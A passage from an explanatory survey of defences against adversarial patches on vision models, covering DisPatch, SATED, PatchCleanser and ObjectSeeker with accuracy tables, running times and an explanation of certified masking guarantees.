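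In a physical test with ten kinds of object, DIFFender raised accuracy from 28.9% to 80.9% when the object faced the camera. But it is slow, as Zheng and colleagues' benchmark showed.

### Regenerating the whole picture with DisPatch

*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) uses a diffusion model without first looking for the patch. It divides the picture into a grid of 32 by 32 cells, marked as alternating black and white like a chessboard. The model regenerates the white cells from the black ones, then the black cells from the white ones. The new cells are combined into a regenerated picture, Ĩ.

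DisPatch then measures how much each pixel changed:

D(i, j) = ‖I(i, j) − Ĩ(i, j)‖

where I is the original picture. It smooths these distances and divides the pixels into two groups, one with small changes and one with large changes. The pixels with large changes get their regenerated values, and the rest stay as they were.

The table shows YOLOv3's AP on pedestrian photographs where every person wears a patch.

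| Defence | No patch | Thys and colleagues' patch | Hu and colleagues' naturalistic patch | Clothing texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0 | 49.8 | 70.7 | 74.7 |
| NutNet | 91.9 | 80.8 | 74.6 | 81.1 |
| PAD | 90.9 | 81.1 | 81.9 | 85.0 |
| Jedi | 93.5 | 75.0 | 76.0 | 89.1 |
| DisPatch | 93.4 | 90.3 | 84.0 | 87.3 |

DisPatch recovered almost all of the AP lost to the conventional patch and about two thirds of the AP lost to the naturalistic one. Averaged over three object detectors and all three attacks, AP was 89.3 with DisPatch and 87.2 with PAD. DisPatch took 0.32 seconds per picture, while PAD took more than a minute. Ma and colleagues still consider DisPatch too slow for self-driving cars and recommend it for recorded video.

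DisPatch was also tested on video of a person wearing a printed patch about 30 cm square. Indoors, it cut the attack's success rate against YOLOv3 from 99% of frames to 20%. A frame counted as a success for the attack unless YOLOv3 found the person with more than 90% confidence, which is a strict test of the defence.

DisPatch repairs pictures but does not flag attacks. It always divides the pixels into two groups, so it replaces some pixels even in a clean picture. A defender could flag pictures where the repair changes the detector's output, but Ma and colleagues did not measure how often this happens with clean pictures.

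To test DisPatch against an adaptive attack, the researchers trained patches both to fool the detector and to change little when the diffusion model regenerated them. The two goals conflicted at almost every training step. Even the smallest weight they tried for the second goal, 0.5, weakened the attack so much that YOLOv3's AP without a defence rose from 49.8 to 76.1. With DisPatch, AP stayed at about 90. A smaller weight might have kept more of the attack's strength, so the attacker's best compromise could lie below 0.5, which they did not test.

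The method assumes that a patch is unlike anything the diffusion model would generate. This is probably true of noisy patches, but less so of patches that Lin and colleagues made with a diffusion model. Ma and colleagues tested only naturalistic patches from a GAN.

### Asking whether a region belongs in the scene

SATED, a defence published by Jing and colleagues in 2026, uses a multimodal language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, to judge whether a region makes sense where it is. For example, four identical flowers floating in front of pedestrians are out of place, even though a flower on its own resembles the images a diffusion model was trained on.

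SATED prompts a language model with a description of patches as small areas that are meant to mislead a model and that differ from the scene in meaning and style. The language model scans the whole picture for such areas, then checks how each one relates to its surroundings. If it finds a connection, such as a face on a person, it checks again whether the area is a patch. It outputs an explanation, a box and a point for each patch, and an instruction for removing the patches. The segmentation model SAM turns the boxes and points into exact outlines, and a diffusion model fills the areas inside them. SATED uses existing models and needs no training on patches.

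The table compares how well three defences located three patches on pedestrians. A patch counts as found if the mask covers at least half of it. The Ivysaur patch resembles a cartoon character.

| Patch | Defence | Patches found | Attacked pictures with noticeable false marks | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flower | NutNet | 85% | 99.7% | 38% |
| Flower | PAD | 55% | 87.5% | 28% |
| Flower | SATED | 85% | 1.0% | 84% |
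| Ivysaur | NutNet | 65% | 99.7% | 31% |
| Ivysaur | PAD | 56% | 88.2% | 38% |
| Ivysaur | SATED | 65% | 4.9% | 77% |
| P1 | NutNet | 8% | 95.1% | 5% |
| P1 | PAD | 71% | 93.1% | 32% |
| P1 | SATED | 81% | 1.0% | 90% |

SATED's main advantage is that it marks very little outside the patch. NutNet found about as many of the flower and Ivysaur patches, but only by masking much more of the picture. SATED missed about a third of the Ivysaur patches. On the object detector Faster R-CNN, it raised AP from 66.4 to 90.7 with the P1 patch and from 79.7 to 95.0 with the flower patch.

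Having the language model consider a region's surroundings contributes less than its role in the design suggests. Without this step, the share of marked pixels outside the patches rose only from 3.7% to 4.4% for the Ivysaur patch, though it rose from 2.5% to 6.7% for another cartoon patch.

SATED relies on the patch being out of place, but a dog printed on a T-shirt may well belong there. The language model might also be responding to the way the researchers pasted the patches in. In one example, it describes the flowers as objects that "appear to be digitally added", a clue that a printed patch would not give. SATED reduced the success rate of APRICOT's printed patches from 7.97% to 2.25%, but those patches look like noise. For other printed patches, Jing and colleagues show examples from videos but don't measure a success rate.

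The SATED paper says that an adaptive attack had almost no effect, but it gives no figures and doesn't describe the attack. It also gives no running time, but SATED is unlikely to be fast because it runs three large models one after another.

### Masks that come with a guarantee

None of the defences above offers the kind of proof that certified defences do. *PatchCleanser* (2021) provides one for any image classifier. The defender prepares a set of masks such that at least one of them covers the whole patch, wherever it is. The method then has three steps:

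1. Classify the picture under each mask. If all the answers agree, return that answer.
2. Otherwise, take each mask whose answer differs from the majority and add every other mask to it in turn. If the answer never changes, return it.
3. If none of these answers survives, return the majority answer.

The guarantee covers every picture that, without a patch, the classifier would label correctly under every possible pair of masks. One mask, C, hides the patch, so the classifier gives the right answer whenever C is applied, whatever a second mask hides. If all the answers in step 1 agree, they are right, because C's answer is one of them. A wrong minority answer fails step 2, because adding C changes it to the right one. If the right answer is in the minority, C's answer passes step 2. The guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows and whatever the patch looks like.

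With 36 masks, a clean picture usually needs 36 runs of the classifier. Checking whether the guarantee covers a picture takes 666 runs, 36 with single masks and 630 with pairs.

A defender who only wants an alarm could stop after step 1 and flag any disagreement. If the classifier is right under every single mask on the clean picture, any wrong answer the patch causes under another mask must disagree with C. But a mask that hides the object in a clean picture can also cause a disagreement.

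According to *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, PatchCleanser classifies 83.9% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly and guarantees the right answer on 62.1% of pictures against one square patch covering 2% of the pixels. That is a patch of about 32 by 32 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture. Brown and colleagues' patches and Doan and colleagues' flowers needed about 10% of the picture to work reliably, so the stated guarantee does not cover them. Larger masks would cover them but would also hide more of the object. To cover two separate patches, the defender would have to use pairs of masks instead of single ones, which increases the number of cases from 36 to several hundred before step 2 begins.

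*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) uses masking to defend object detectors against patches that hide objects. The defender doesn't need to know the patch's size or shape in advance. For some objects in a picture, but not all, the method can prove that no single patch within its assumptions could hide them, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence.

The false alarms on 28.2% of clean pictures are a serious drawback for everyday use, and so are the running times of 1.4 to 5 seconds per picture that Feng and colleagues measured. The limit to a single patch can also matter a great deal. When every pedestrian in Ma and colleagues' tests wore one of Thys and colleagues' patches, ObjectSeeker lowered Faster R-CNN's AP from 51.0 to 18.4. Zheng and colleagues found almost no loss when they added a second patch, so performance outside the guarantee seems to depend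 heavily on the set-up.
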